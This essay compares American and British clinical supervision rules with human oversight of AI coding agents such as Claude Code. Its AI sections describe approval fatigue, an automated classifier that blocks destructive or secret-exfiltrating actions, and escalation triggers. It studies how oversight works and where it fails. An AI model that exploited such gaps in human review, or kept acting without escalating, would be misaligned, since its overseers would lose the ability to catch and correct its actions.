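# What Clinical Supervision Rules Suggest About Overseeing AI Agents

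## Delegation and supervision in medicine

In clinical supervision, one clinician (the delegate) treats patients while another (the supervisor), usually a fully licensed physician, oversees the work and keeps at least some of the responsibility for it. Every such arrangement requires a decision about supervision intensity, meaning how much of the delegate's work the supervisor checks, how soon, and how available the supervisor is in the meantime. American states, hospitals and training programmes have written detailed rules about this. People who delegate work to AI systems now have to make the same decision with much less guidance.

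At a clinic in Texas, a nurse practitioner (NP), a nurse with graduate training who diagnoses and prescribes, can check a patient's blood pressure and renew the patient's blood pressure drug without a physician in the room. Perhaps no physician will ever read the record. The Texas Legislature's *Occupations Code* allows this because the NP and a physician have signed a "prescriptive authority agreement". The agreement names the categories of drugs the NP may or may not prescribe, gives a plan for consultations and emergencies, and requires the two to meet at least once a month and review some charts. They decide how many charts to review, and the Texas Medical Board, which licenses the state's physicians, suggests that they consider the NP's experience, how long they have worked together, whether they share a site and how complex the patients are. Outside hospitals and practices for underserved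 patients, one physician may have such agreements with up to the equivalent of seven full-time delegates. To refill a controlled drug, such as some sedatives, the NP must first consult the physician and note the consultation in the chart.

Under the code's general rule, a physician "remains responsible" for delegated medical acts. But under a later section, signing the agreement does not by itself make the physician liable for what the NP does, unless the physician had reason to think the NP incompetent. The physician therefore seems to be responsible more for choosing and supervising the NP properly than for each prescription.

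Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, to fix a bug. Claude Code is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools to take several steps towards a goal someone has set. The term is loose. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that there is no generally agreed definition, and counts any AI system with tools that let it act. While fixing the bug, the agent edits a settings file that the programmer never looks at. Until recently, the tool stopped by default to ask permission for such a step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14 new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would go ahead without asking. Instead, an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The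 programmer is now in roughly the same position as the Texas physician, having granted the authority for the work and having to decide how much of it to read.

### The delegates and their rule-makers

The clinical delegates considered here fall into four groups. Residents are doctors who have finished medical school and are training in a specialty. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME, 2026), which accredits their programmes, counted 167,083 residents and fellows (trainees in a subspecialty) in 2024–2025. Nurse practitioners (NPs) are the largest group. *NP, PA and RN compensation in 2025*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports a federal count of 323,040 for May 2025, while KFF's *Total Number of Nurse Practitioners* (2026), which uses a different measure, gives 375,650. Physician assistants or associates (PAs), who are trained to practise medicine in a team with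 physicians, numbered 162,150 in the same federal data.

The smallest group, nurse anesthetists, give anesthesia and monitor the patient while it lasts. There are about 54,500 of them, according to *What is the CRNA/nurse anesthesiologist job outlook?* (2026) from AANA, their professional association. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nurse Anesthetists, Nurse Midwives, and Nurse Practitioners*, they and NPs need at least a master's degree and, generally, national certification and a state licence. Nurse anesthetists also need a year in critical care before training. Physicians can delegate to them very broadly. In a Texas hospital, a physician orders the anesthetic but need not specify a drug, dose or technique; the nurse anesthetist chooses these within the hospital's policies.

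State legislatures set the framework for NPs and PAs, and the rules vary by state. *State Practice Environment* (2026), from the NPs' professional association, AANP, sorts the states into three classes. States with full practice authority let NPs evaluate, diagnose and prescribe under the nursing board alone. "Reduced" states require a career-long collaborative agreement with another health provider, or limit the settings in which NPs do some of their work. "Restricted" states require career-long supervision, delegation or team management. Becker's Physician Leadership's *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (2026) counts 27 states plus Washington, D.C., in the first class. A state that requires supervision only at the start of an NP's career can still count as full practice, and AAFP's guide for family physicians, *Legal requirements for supervising non-physician clinicians*, lists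 several such states. According to the same guide, nearly all states require some supervision or collaboration for PAs.

Medical boards generally govern PAs, though some states have separate PA boards, and nursing boards govern NPs. State legislatures determine how much discretion these boards have. Texas law gives its medical board little. The board may not add to the required contents of a prescriptive authority agreement, and it must avoid blanket prohibitions on delegation except where they are absolutely necessary.

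Hospitals and other employers can then add their own policies. In Texas, for example, an NP who prescribes at a hospital does so under orders or protocols that follow policies the medical staff has approved. Payers can also set supervision rules. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, requires physicians to supervise nurse anesthetists. *APRN Legislative Updates* (Livanos, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would remove this requirement.

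The training body is the main rule-maker for residents. ACGME's *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026) requires a resident's clinical duties to depend on year of training, ability, patient safety, the severity and complexity of the patient's illness, and available support. This standard fits duties to the individual trainee and patient much more closely than a statute about a whole profession can.

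### What supervision is for

Patient safety is a real purpose of clinical supervision and the one usually cited. The AAFP asks the supervising physician to make sure that each delegated activity fits the delegate's education and experience, and to keep reviewing the work. But supervision also serves other purposes, and anyone copying a rule into another field should first find out which purpose it served.

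Supervising residents is partly a way of teaching them. ACGME calls "graded authority and responsibility" a core tenet of residency, meaning that trainees take on more as they show they can handle it. A senior physician may go over a case that the resident almost certainly got right, because the resident can learn from discussing it. Some of that time would seem wasted if the only purpose of supervision were to catch errors.

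Money is another reason. A payer can make supervision a condition of payment, as Medicare does with anesthesia, and a hospital then has to supervise even if it sees no clinical need. Federal money can also encourage states to loosen supervision rules. Livanos describes a five-year, $50 billion rural health programme in which the agency that runs Medicare scores states partly on their NP laws, using the NP association's own map. New Jersey and Tennessee promised to enact full practice authority, and New Jersey could lose the funds tied to that promise if it doesn't do so by the end of 2027.

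Supervision rules can change for reasons that have little to do with error rates, as they did in New Jersey. The state waived its requirement for agreements between physicians and advanced practice nurses (the group that includes NPs) in 2020, at the start of the pandemic. The waiver outlasted most others of its kind and expired on April 2, 2026, because the governor had ended the state of emergency. Nurses who had worked for nearly six years without an agreement then needed one. A new law later let some of them practise without one if they have 5,000 hours of experience, work in primary or behavioural health care, and meet certain other conditions. The agreements may protect patients, but the dates on which they lapsed and returned are not evidence either way.

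The professions also have their own interests in supervision rules. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main physicians' lobby, campaigns against bills that loosen supervision. Its *State Advocacy Update* (2026) describes that year's proposals as attempts to "weaken" collaboration and supervision requirements, and the AMA counted 33 bills defeated outright across fifteen states in 2025. Livanos, who works for the national council of nursing boards, which recommends full practice authority, labels bills that would tighten the rules "retaliatory legislation". One of these, in Missouri, would require a physician to stay actively involved with every patient. Both sides appeal to patients' welfare, but both speak for people whose work depends on the outcome, so neither side's description is strong evidence of a rule's purpose.

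### When a review is worth its cost

If we set the other purposes aside and ask only about catching errors, a small model covers most of what follows. Reviewing a case is worth it when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the delegate has made an error, d is the chance that the reviewer catches it in time, L is the harm that catching it avoids, and c is the burden of the review, including any delay to the patient or the task.

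Suppose the delegate errs in 2% of cases, the reviewer catches half of those errors in time, an uncaught error does $5,000 of harm, and a review costs $20. The expected benefit of reviewing a case is 0.02 × 0.5 × $5,000, or $50, so every case is worth reviewing. If the reviewer catches only 10% of the errors in time, the expected benefit falls to $10 and each review loses $10 on average. Review is then no longer worthwhile, even though the delegate's error rate and the harm per error are unchanged. With these numbers, review breaks even when the reviewer catches 20% of errors in time.

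A rule can require a review but can't easily require a high d, because a signature looks the same whether or not the supervisor read the record.

Anthropic has measured d for one kind of review. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced one permission prompt partway through each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. These results call for caution because the testers were working in a mock environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic was making the case for a product that asks users less often. A programmer guarding a live database might well do better. The mock setting is less likely to explain the decline over a session, since it didn't change, though bored testers may lose focus faster than people who care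 about the result. The decline is also consistent with ordinary use, where users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem "approval fatigue".

This complicates the model because its terms are not independent. Clicking "approve" costs far less than $20, so each prompt seems worthwhile on its own, but enough prompts lower d for all of them, including the one that matters. Asking less often about bigger things may work better. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it gives them, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, so 39% is not a catch rate. The reviewer can also be software. The automated classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

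A weak reviewer can still be worth having when the stakes are high. With d at 10% and p at 2%, review pays again once L passes $10,000. Anthropic's advice follows this logic and still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Such cases may be fairly rare. In the company's study of agent autonomy, only 0.8% of actions by agents on its public interface appeared irreversible, although Anthropic's own model classified the actions.

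The model omits two benefits of review. Review can improve the delegate's later work, which is the main reason for supervising residents. Estimating p also requires checking some cases, so reviewing a sample can be worthwhile even when the model gives a negative net value for reviewing each case.

### Five controls, and a delegate that is software

Medicine's rules act on these quantities through five controls:

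- Presence rules set how near the supervisor must be while the delegate works, which mainly affects whether anyone can catch an error in time.
- Task lists spell out the acts, drugs or procedures a delegate may undertake, and so keep the cases with a high p or a high L away from that delegate.
- Chart review has the supervisor read records after the delegate has acted, often too late for the patient in the chart but perhaps not for the next one.
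- Supervision ratios cap the number of delegates per supervisor, so that the supervisor's attention, and d with it, does not wear too thin.
- Independence thresholds set the hours, case count or judged competence after which supervision shrinks or ends, on the theory that p has by then fallen far enough (below 0.8%, in the example with d at 50%).

The Texas clinic agreement relies on the drug list, the chart review and the ratio. For hospitals and long-term care facilities, the code also requires continuous supervision, though the physician need not be there all the time. NPs need an agreement however many years they have practiced, and since 2019 new agreements have required monthly meetings regardless of how long the NP and physician have worked together.

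The nearest equivalent for AI agents is tiered autonomy, which lets an agent act with less supervision on some tasks than on others and moves tasks between levels based on evidence. Claude Code's auto mode has some of this. Most actions go through, but the classifier never approves a few kinds, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside address. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user. Users had been loosening supervision on their own well before the default changed. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, so they had not simply stopped watching. Independence thresholds in medicine depend on the delegate's hours,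 whereas here autonomy grew with the supervisor's experience, and a user's growing comfort is only indirect evidence of how often the agent errs.

Each control raises two separate questions: whether evidence supports it in medicine, where legislatures have often adopted or dropped rules for other reasons, and whether it would work when the delegate is software. The answers may differ. Ratios are based on the limits of a supervisor's attention, which still apply when the delegate is a program. An hours threshold assumes that the delegate who finishes the hours is the same one who started them, but a software update can make that assumption false overnight.

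## How near the supervisor must be

A supervisor can stop an error only if they learn of it in time. Rules about the supervisor's presence are meant to make this possible. Two American scales define levels of presence in detail, but they use "direct" to mean different things.

### Two scales of presence

Medicare defines personal, direct and general supervision in *Diagnostic x-ray tests, diagnostic laboratory tests, and other diagnostic tests*, a regulation published online in the government's eCFR. ACGME's categories for residents are direct supervision, indirect supervision and oversight.

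| Level | Where the supervisor is | How soon help must come |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare, personal | In the room | At once |
| Medicare, direct | In the office suite, or on live video except for some surgery | Immediately |
| Medicare, general | Anywhere | No set time |
| ACGME, direct | With the resident for the key portions, or monitoring the care live from elsewhere | At once |
| ACGME, indirect | Elsewhere, neither watching nor listening | Immediately, with direct supervision available if the case needs it |
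| ACGME, oversight | Elsewhere | After the care, as review and feedback |

A supervisor down the corridor therefore meets Medicare's requirement for direct supervision but only ACGME's requirement for indirect supervision. ACGME's direct supervision is closer to what Medicare calls personal supervision.

Medicare sets the required level of supervision for each service. Apart from listed exceptions such as mammography, every diagnostic test under the rule needs at least general supervision, and some need direct or personal supervision throughout. A technician who takes a chest x-ray at a patient's home works under general supervision. The physician keeps overall control and is responsible for the technician's training and the equipment, but may be miles away. If a test lacks the required supervision, Medicare treats it as not "reasonable and necessary" and doesn't pay for it.

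The same levels apply to treatment. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), services that a physician's staff provide as part of the physician's own care generally need direct supervision, but designated care management and behavioural health services need only general supervision. For hospital outpatient treatment, the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) makes general supervision the default and lets the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, assign some services a higher level.

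Medicare's supervision requirements depend mainly on the service, but also on the people involved. Where state law allows, a qualified radiologist assistant may perform, under direct supervision, a test that would otherwise need a physician in the room. The eCFR also lists nurse practitioners, physician assistants and nurse anesthetists among those who may supervise tests if their state permits it, so a clinician can be a delegate for one task and a supervisor for another.

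ACGME requires first-year residents to begin under direct supervision. After that, the level of supervision depends on the resident's ability and the patient's condition. Specialty committees may name activities that need a particular level, and each programme must define when a supervisor has to be physically present. A resident who has long handled a condition alone may again be supervised more closely when a patient is unusually sick.

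### Presence by video

During the COVID-19 pandemic, CMS began letting supervisors provide direct supervision over live video, and it extended the arrangement several times before making it permanent. Reed Smith's *CMS makes permanent virtual direct supervision for diagnostic tests* gives October 31, 2025 as the date of the final rule and January 1, 2026 as the date it took effect. CMS's *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary* confirms that the link must carry both sound and picture, so a supervisor on the telephone doesn't count.

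The rule covers diagnostic tests and services such as cardiac and pulmonary rehabilitation. It excludes operations with the payment codes 010 and 090, which mean that the fee also covers ten or ninety days of follow-up. The law firm Venable (2026) attributes the exclusion to the need for rapid intervention on site. A supervisor on video can give advice but can't take over the operation. Personal supervision still requires a physician in the room.

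Medicare's video rule requires the supervisor to be immediately available but not to watch the service, just as a physician supervising from the next office never had to watch. ACGME's remote version of direct supervision does require concurrent monitoring. CMS also let teaching physicians be present virtually in some circumstances, according to Hooper Lundy's *CMS Finalizes Digital Health Proposals in 2026 Physician Fee Schedule* (2025).

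There is little evidence on whether video supervision is as safe as in-person supervision. *Virtual Supervision in Graduate Medical Education* (2024), a systematic review, found that residents and supervisors in various specialties could work by video and that it helped them communicate, despite some technical trouble. But the review found weaknesses in how the studies chose participants, measured outcomes and dealt with confounding. The evidence suggests that video supervision is workable, but doesn't show that it is equivalent.

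### Two trials of a closer supervisor

Two randomised trials tested whether moving a senior doctor closer improves care. In *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety*, Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018) studied 22 attending physicians, the senior doctors responsible for patients on a teaching ward. During the nine-month trial, each attending spent one period joining the residents' work rounds on patients already in the hospital and another period available but away from those rounds, in random order. The investigators hypothesised that closer supervision would improve both safety and education, according to the trial's registry entry, Mass General Brigham's *The Effect of Intensive Inpatient Attending Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety*.

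Across 1,259 patients, the teams made 91.1 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days with the attending on rounds and 107.6 without. That is a 15% reduction, or about one error fewer every 61 patient-days. The difference could easily be chance (P = 0.21), but the trial was too imprecise to show that the attendings made no difference to errors.

The effects on training were clearer. Teams discussed these patients for an average of 202 minutes either way, but interns (first-year residents) spoke for 55 minutes with an attending present and 64 without. Among the more senior residents, 58% felt autonomous with the attending present and 97% without. Attendings rated the quality of care higher when they had joined the rounds. Ciarkowski, a hospital physician at the University of Utah, cautions that the trial took place at a single centre that emphasises resident autonomy, so other programmes might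 get different results.

*A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit* (Kerlin, Small and colleagues, 2013) tested a more expensive form of on-site supervision: keeping an intensivist, a physician who specialises in intensive care, in the unit overnight. About a third of American academic intensive care units already did this. The investigators randomly assigned whole weeks in a 24-bed unit at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital. In some weeks, an intensivist worked in the unit alongside the residents from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. In the others, the residents covered the night and could telephone the daytime intensivists and fellows at home.

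In the year-long trial of 1,598 patients, having an intensivist on site did not shorten stays. The rate of discharge from the unit was 0.98 times the rate with telephone cover (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.09). In the unit, 19% of patients died with an intensivist on site and 18% with telephone cover. The confidence interval for the relative risk of death was 0.90 to 1.28, so the trial does not rule out a 10% reduction, which would matter in a unit where nearly one patient in five dies. The results were no better for patients who arrived at night or for the sickest patients.

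Medicare would not accept the telephone arrangement as direct supervision, since it excludes audio-only contact. In the one demanding setting the trial studied, supervising competent residents by telephone led to much the same measured outcomes as having a specialist on site. Medicare's rule governs different services, though, so the trial doesn't show that the exclusion is wrong.

### More supervision, or any at all?

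Someone who favours close supervision can object that both trials added a supervisor to a service that already had enough supervision. The control groups support this objection, since neither trial tested leaving trainees on their own. On the ward, attendings still supervised residents in person for new admissions and met them later in the day to discuss the other patients, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of increased inpatient attending physician supervision on medical errors, patient safety* (2019). At Pennsylvania, the unit expected residents to review every new admission and critical event with a fellow or an intensivist within an hour.

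If this objection is right, an extra supervisor should help more where existing cover is thin. Kerlin and colleagues cite an observational study consistent with this. Among 22 units where intensivists did not routinely care for patients by day, those with an intensivist at night had lower mortality after adjustment for risk. Among 27 units with strong daytime cover, night intensivists were not associated with lower mortality. But hospitals that pay for night intensivists may differ in other ways. In the Pennsylvania trial, the night intensivist did not shorten stays more from July to early September, when the residents were newest, than at other times, but ten weeks in one unit is weak evidence.

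The wider literature suggests the type of work matters too. ACOI, an association of osteopathic internists, summarises a systematic review in which closer supervision improved care and education even in activities that already had supervision, such as clinic and surgery. The review found only one study of extra attending supervision at night. According to an independent appraisal, *A systematic review* (2013), the reviewers may have missed relevant studies, and the studies they included were of limited quality.

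The case for direct supervision is strongest in invasive procedures. Pooled studies link it to about a third fewer deaths in surgery and about two-thirds fewer complications in other invasive procedures. A plausible reason is that a badly placed needle can do its damage at once, whereas a wrong drug order on a ward often leaves time for someone to correct it. In the supervision model, d (the chance of catching the error in time) may be close to zero for the needle unless the supervisor is already there. This supports watching procedures more than it supports having a senior doctor repeat the morning round.

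### When help depends on asking

Once the supervisor leaves the room, d depends largely on escalation, where the delegate hands over a case that is uncertain, risky or out of scope. The value of d is then roughly the chance that the delegate raises the problem, multiplied by the chance that the supervisor then fixes it in time. A supervisor who would fix 90% of the errors brought to her, but hears about only a third of all errors, fixes 30% overall. Delegates can't report errors they haven't noticed, although they may still ask for help because a case feels difficult.

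Trainees often have reasons not to ask for help. Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2009), in *Preserving professional credibility*, observed teaching teams in three Canadian hospitals for 216 hours and then conducted 36 interviews using videotaped cases. As their title indicates, asking for help can put a trainee's credibility at stake. A synthesis of research, *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, adds worries about bad evaluations and lost autonomy. Supervisors make trainees more reluctant to call when they mention how busy they are or complain about earlier calls. That reluctance may matter only when the need to call is unclear, but a second opinion could be most useful in those cases.

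Junior surgeons who ask for help may immediately lose the chance to do a procedure themselves. One resident interviewed for *Surgical residents’ approach to training* explained the hesitation by saying, "You don’t want to take away your shot at trying something." Doctors in *Complications Rate and a Multidimensional Analysis of Their Causes of Tube Thoracostomy*, a study of chest-tube insertion, said they had not called a supervisor outside working hours because they feared making him angry, wanted him to rest, or were too proud to ask.

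Interviews can reveal such motives but not how common they are. *Configurations for obtaining in-consultation assistance from supervisors in general practice training*, a survey of general practice trainees, measured one of them. It found that 19% of trainees thought seeking help during a consultation lowered the patient's view of their competence, while 25% thought it raised it. Trainees who had spent less than six months at their practice were more likely to expect harm to their image, though the estimate is imprecise. Newcomers may therefore be more reluctant to ask for help when they know the practice least.

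Supervisors who are formally available are sometimes hard to reach in practice. In the five hospitals studied in *First-year residents’ experiences of uncertainty in rural and urban emergency departments*, only the largest emergency department reliably had senior doctors on site around the clock. Even there, they could be in surgery, handling trauma cases or asleep at night. Residents were more reluctant to ask for help on evening and night shifts, and not knowing whether anyone would be free added to their uncertainty.

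One remedy is to make some calls compulsory, so that residents call because a specified event has occurred and don't have to admit doubt. ACGME already requires programmes to set guidelines for when residents must contact a supervisor. In September 2026, it proposed that each programme adopt a supervision policy covering how and when residents must report changes in a patient's condition, and which procedures need direct supervision. The change would take effect in July 2028 and keep the three existing levels of supervision.

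The one-hour rule at Pennsylvania worked this way. Intensivists at home received a median of two calls a night, and so did fellows. On nights with an intensivist in the unit, that doctor evaluated a median of four new patients and two others. The additional examinations may not have improved outcomes because, under the rule, residents were already calling about the cases that mattered most. The trial did not test that explanation.

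### Matching the levels to an AI agent

Physical distance matters little when supervising software. A programmer can stop an agent from another continent as quickly as from the next desk if she is watching and the tool lets her interrupt. How much the supervisor sees and how soon she can step in are the parts of the clinical scales that apply to agents.

Requiring an agent to wait for approval before every action is closest to Medicare's personal supervision and ACGME's direct supervision. It is stricter in one way, because a resident doesn't normally stop for permission at each step when an attending is beside her. But an attending in the room can examine the patient and notice what the resident missed, whereas an approval prompt may show only the proposed step. A supervisor who is present may also fail to pay attention, as when most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

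An agent that can ask questions while it works is under ACGME's indirect supervision, or Medicare's direct supervision, only if someone can answer immediately. If the agent keeps working while the user is asleep, it is supervised more loosely than either category requires. An agent doesn't have to fear a supervisor's anger, but it can be confidently wrong and so never ask. Requiring it to contact a person at specified events addresses this better than telling it to ask when unsure. The user can list those events, such as deleting a database or paying a new recipient, and separate software can pause the agent when one occurs.

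An agent is under oversight when someone reads its log afterwards. The reader can correct the next run but may be too late to correct this one, so this level suits reversible work. If nobody reads the log, the closest match is Medicare's general supervision, under which the physician is responsible for the technician's training and the x-ray machine. The user is similarly responsible for how she set up the agent and its tools.

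## Task lists, drug lists and written protocols

Which tasks a delegate may take on matters more when the supervisor sees less of the work. A task list specifies the permitted tasks in advance. In American medicine, this list is usually spread over several documents.

### Practice agreements and privileges

A PA practice agreement can be quite general. Stanford Health Care's *Advanced Practice Collaborative Practice Agreement* (2021) lets each PA perform the medical services in which they have "demonstrated competency", and leaves the details to a privilege form. A privilege is a hospital's permission for a named clinician to do a certain procedure or kind of work.

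At Stanford, every privilege comes with a written procedure that sets one of three levels of supervision: the physician must be reachable by telephone or other electronic means, on the premises, or at the bedside. The same PA may therefore do one procedure with the physician at home and another only with the physician in the room. When a case exceeds the PA's competence, the PA must consult a physician or refer the patient. Signing the privilege form does not make a physician responsible for the PA's work, because each physician is responsible only while acting as the supervisor.

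California's NPs need a "standardized procedure" for work that would otherwise count as practising medicine, unless they have qualified to practise without one. Nurses, physicians and administrators write it together. State regulations require it to specify what the nurse may do and in what circumstances, what training the nurse needs, how the employer will assess competence, how closely a physician must supervise, and any circumstances in which the nurse must contact the physician immediately.

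Some states require a medical board or other state body to approve such protocols, according to the AAFP's *Guidelines on the Supervision of Non-Physician Clinicians (NPCs)*. The guidelines state that no written protocol can cover every clinical situation, but they call for a clear understanding about the common ones.

### One request for a new privilege

Suppose a PA on a liver ward in California wants to start doing paracentesis, which means draining fluid from the abdomen through a needle. Many hospitals follow roughly this sequence.

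A physician assistant (PA) asks her department to add paracentesis to her privilege form and attaches proof of training. If the hospital has no standardized procedure for PAs who do paracentesis, the department writes one. It might exclude pregnant patients, require ultrasound to choose the site, and require her to stop and call a physician if she draws blood. The department head then decides whether to support the request.

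Next, an experienced clinician watches her do the procedure. Hospitals call this proctoring. A sample agreement from SCAN Health Plan, a Californian insurer, requires proctoring to meet minimum standards for each new procedure. Her hospital might ask for five successful drainages. A credentials committee reviews the proctor's reports and her application. The medical staff's executive committee then makes a recommendation, and the hospital's governing board grants the privilege. Some hospitals grant the privilege first and then proctor the early cases.

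Her form now lists paracentesis, perhaps with a physician available by telephone. Draining fluid from around a lung uses a similar needle, but she still may not do it because it is a separate privilege. Stanford also reviews its practice agreement whenever it appoints or reappoints a PA, and when circumstances change, so the list can shrink as well as grow.

### Drug lists

Federal law sorts controlled drugs into five schedules. Schedule I drugs have no accepted medical use, and the potential for abuse falls from Schedule II, which includes oxycodone, to Schedule V. States decide which schedules a delegate may prescribe from. In Texas, a physician may let a delegate prescribe Schedule III to V drugs for up to 90 days, including refills, but Schedule II drugs only in hospitals and hospice care. Stanford's agreement covers Schedules II to V, though PAs may order Schedule II drugs only when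 the standard of care for the condition calls for them. A PA seeing an outpatient with severe pain could therefore prescribe oxycodone at Stanford but usually not in Texas.

Schedules are easy to enforce because a pharmacist can check the drug against the prescriber's authority. But they rank drugs by risk of abuse and dependence, so they are a poor guide to the harm an ordinary mistake can do. Insulin and the blood thinner warfarin are on no schedule, but a wrong dose of either can kill. A list may also include two drugs that are dangerous together. Opioids and benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) can each be suitable for a patient, but taken together they can stop the patient's breathing. Utah's prescribing pilots use the same kind of control, limiting AI systems to listed drugs.

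### Britain's associates without a national scope

Britain imported the PA role from the United States without agreeing on a national list of tasks. According to *The Leng review* (2025), PAs have worked in the National Health Service (NHS) since 2002. Anaesthesia associates (AAs), who help give anaesthesia under an anaesthetist's supervision, followed in 2004. In 2006, the Department of Health and two royal colleges, the professional bodies for medical specialties, published a competency framework for PAs. Such a framework describes what a trained PA should be able to do but leaves open what an employer may ask a PA to do.

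This mattered less while there were few PAs. In 2015, when the Health Secretary announced 1,000 PAs for general practice, fewer than 20 worked there. A 2023 workforce plan called for a fivefold expansion, and by June 2024 primary care employed the equivalent of more than 2,000 full-time PAs. Leng found that some employers used PAs to fill gaps in doctors' rotas without allowing for their shorter training or making sure that supervisors had enough time. Relatives of some patients who died after seeing PAs told her they would have sought further help if they had known that no doctor had been consulted.

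Doctors' organisations began writing their own limits. In its submission to the review (2025), the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, lists a "safe scope of practice" from March 2024. The Royal College of Physicians issued interim guidance in December 2024. According to Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners (GPs), the guidance let PAs assess acutely ill patients only if the supervisor promptly reviewed them in person. The Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) instead referred to a scope agreed for each PA in the practice. A PA's permitted work could depend on which document the employer followed. The General Medical Council, the doctors' regulator, also began regulating both roles in December 2024, but the Royal College of Physicians was still calling for a clear scope in March 2025.

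Leng's review, published on July 16, 2025, found the research too weak to show whether PAs in primary care were safe. She therefore also relied on professional opinion, including a survey of 8,558 staff, in which PAs were significantly more likely than doctors to consider certain tasks suitable for PAs. According to NHS England (2025), the reported safety concerns were almost always about making a diagnosis and choosing the first treatment, particularly in primary care and emergency departments.

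Following that pattern, Leng's central restriction was that PAs should not see "undifferentiated" patients except within clearly defined national protocols. Waters (2026), in *PAs' work in radiology defined in draft guidance by college*, describes these as patients with new signs and symptoms whom nobody has yet clinically assessed. Leng also recommended renaming PAs "assistants", giving each a named supervising doctor, and requiring two years in hospitals before work in primary care or mental health. With further training, PAs might gain the right to prescribe. AAs would keep to the interim scope their royal college had already written.

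Streeting (2025), the Health Secretary who had commissioned the review, accepted all 18 recommendations the same day. But the review's remit had excluded a detailed scope for each setting, so the main exception depended on protocols that did not yet exist. The BMA called the review an "inadequate response" (Ireland, 2025, *PAs and AAs ‘should be renamed assistants’*) and, according to Pulse, criticised the lack of a national scope.

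NHS England then gave employers shifting instructions. It first told them that PAs in primary care and emergency departments must neither triage patients nor see undifferentiated ones. It later allowed PAs to see adults triaged as having minor ailments, under protocols agreed by two royal colleges. Pulse's *NHSE FAQ waters down physician associate review actions for GP practices* reported that local GP leaders feared this would "muddy the water". *Paraprofessionals as liminal professionals* (McGivern, 2026) draws on 126 interviews in five hospitals in England and Scotland, in which PAs said their scope and regulation remained ambiguous.

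Supporters of the associates have gone to court, arguing that the review found no evidence that associates were unsafe and that ministers acted without publishing an assessment of the likely effects. A judge refused permission for the case without a hearing. According to Fitness to Practise News' *High Court considers challenge to implementation of Leng Review* (2026), Mr Justice Sheldon heard a renewed request that September and reserved his decision. Much of the dispute is about the burden of proof. Associates can fairly say that nobody has shown them to be unsafe, but doctors can reply that their safety with undiagnosed patients hasn't been shown either.

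Leng's draft protocol, which appeared in October 2026, would let PAs see undifferentiated patients if they work in a consultant-led team and the supervisor makes the final diagnosis, as Pye (2026) reports in *PA consultation 'lacks transparency' as stakeholders remain unpublished, says BMA*. DAUK (2026), a doctors' campaign group, describes a narrower exception for general practice. Practices could give PAs patients with minor ailments after triage, and a GP would review the list and stay on site. The government says the final protocol will be advisory.

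The BMA wants no exception and called the draft "doomed to repeat the same mistakes" (Pye, 2026, *BMA criticises proposals for PAs to see some undifferentiated patients*). DAUK also objects that a PA's permitted work would depend on the supervisor's confidence in that PA. In DAUK's *Physicians standing together* (2026), 28 named and 11 unnamed doctors asked the Royal College of Physicians to reject the draft. In November the Royal College of Radiologists published its own draft, which bars PAs from assessing new symptoms, prescribing or referring patients for imaging. On December 4 the government was still consulting 84 organisations, which it had refused to name. Britain still has no settled national list more than twenty years after the first PAs arrived.

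### What a task's name leaves out

The argument over undifferentiated patients exposes a weakness in any task list, which is that the risk of a task depends on the case. "Assess headache" covers both a tension headache, which needs little more than a painkiller, and bleeding around the brain, which can kill within hours. Telling them apart is the skilled part of the work, and someone has to do it before the patient can be matched to the right line of the list. Matt Kneale, DAUK's co-chair, raises this objection to the draft protocol, saying that triage can't reveal "which apparently minor presentation is hiding serious disease".

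A proposed job description for PAs, reproduced by Pulse, has the same problem. The PA is to be an initial point of assessment for "minor or common conditions" but may not see undifferentiated patients, so someone must decide that the condition is minor before the initial assessment. Research is limited, but Greenhalgh and McKee (2025), in *Physician associates and anaesthetic associates in UK*, found that PAs seemed to struggle in primary care, where the cases were more diverse and the decisions less certain. Supervision and institutional support were also weaker there, so the mix of cases may not fully explain the difficulty.

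Protocols try to close the gap with exclusion criteria, which remove certain patients from a permitted task, and with mandatory referral, which sends them to a physician. For headache, a protocol might borrow the Ottawa rule for subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. Doctors using the rule investigate further if an alert patient with a sudden severe headache meets any one of six criteria:

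- age 40 or over
- neck pain or stiffness
- a witnessed loss of consciousness
- onset during exertion
- pain that peaked instantly
- limited neck movement on examination

Perry, Stiell and colleagues (2013), in *Clinical Decision Rules to Rule Out Subarachnoid Hemorrhage for Acute Headache*, refined the rule on 2,131 emergency patients, of whom 132 had a subarachnoid haemorrhage. It flagged all 132, along with about 1,700 of the 1,999 others. If a delegate had referred every flagged patient to a physician, roughly 300 patients, or 14% of the total, would have remained with the delegate. Criteria strict enough to catch nearly every dangerous case may therefore return most of the work to the physician. Applying them also takes some skill, since the delegate must examine the neck and recognise which headaches the rule covers.

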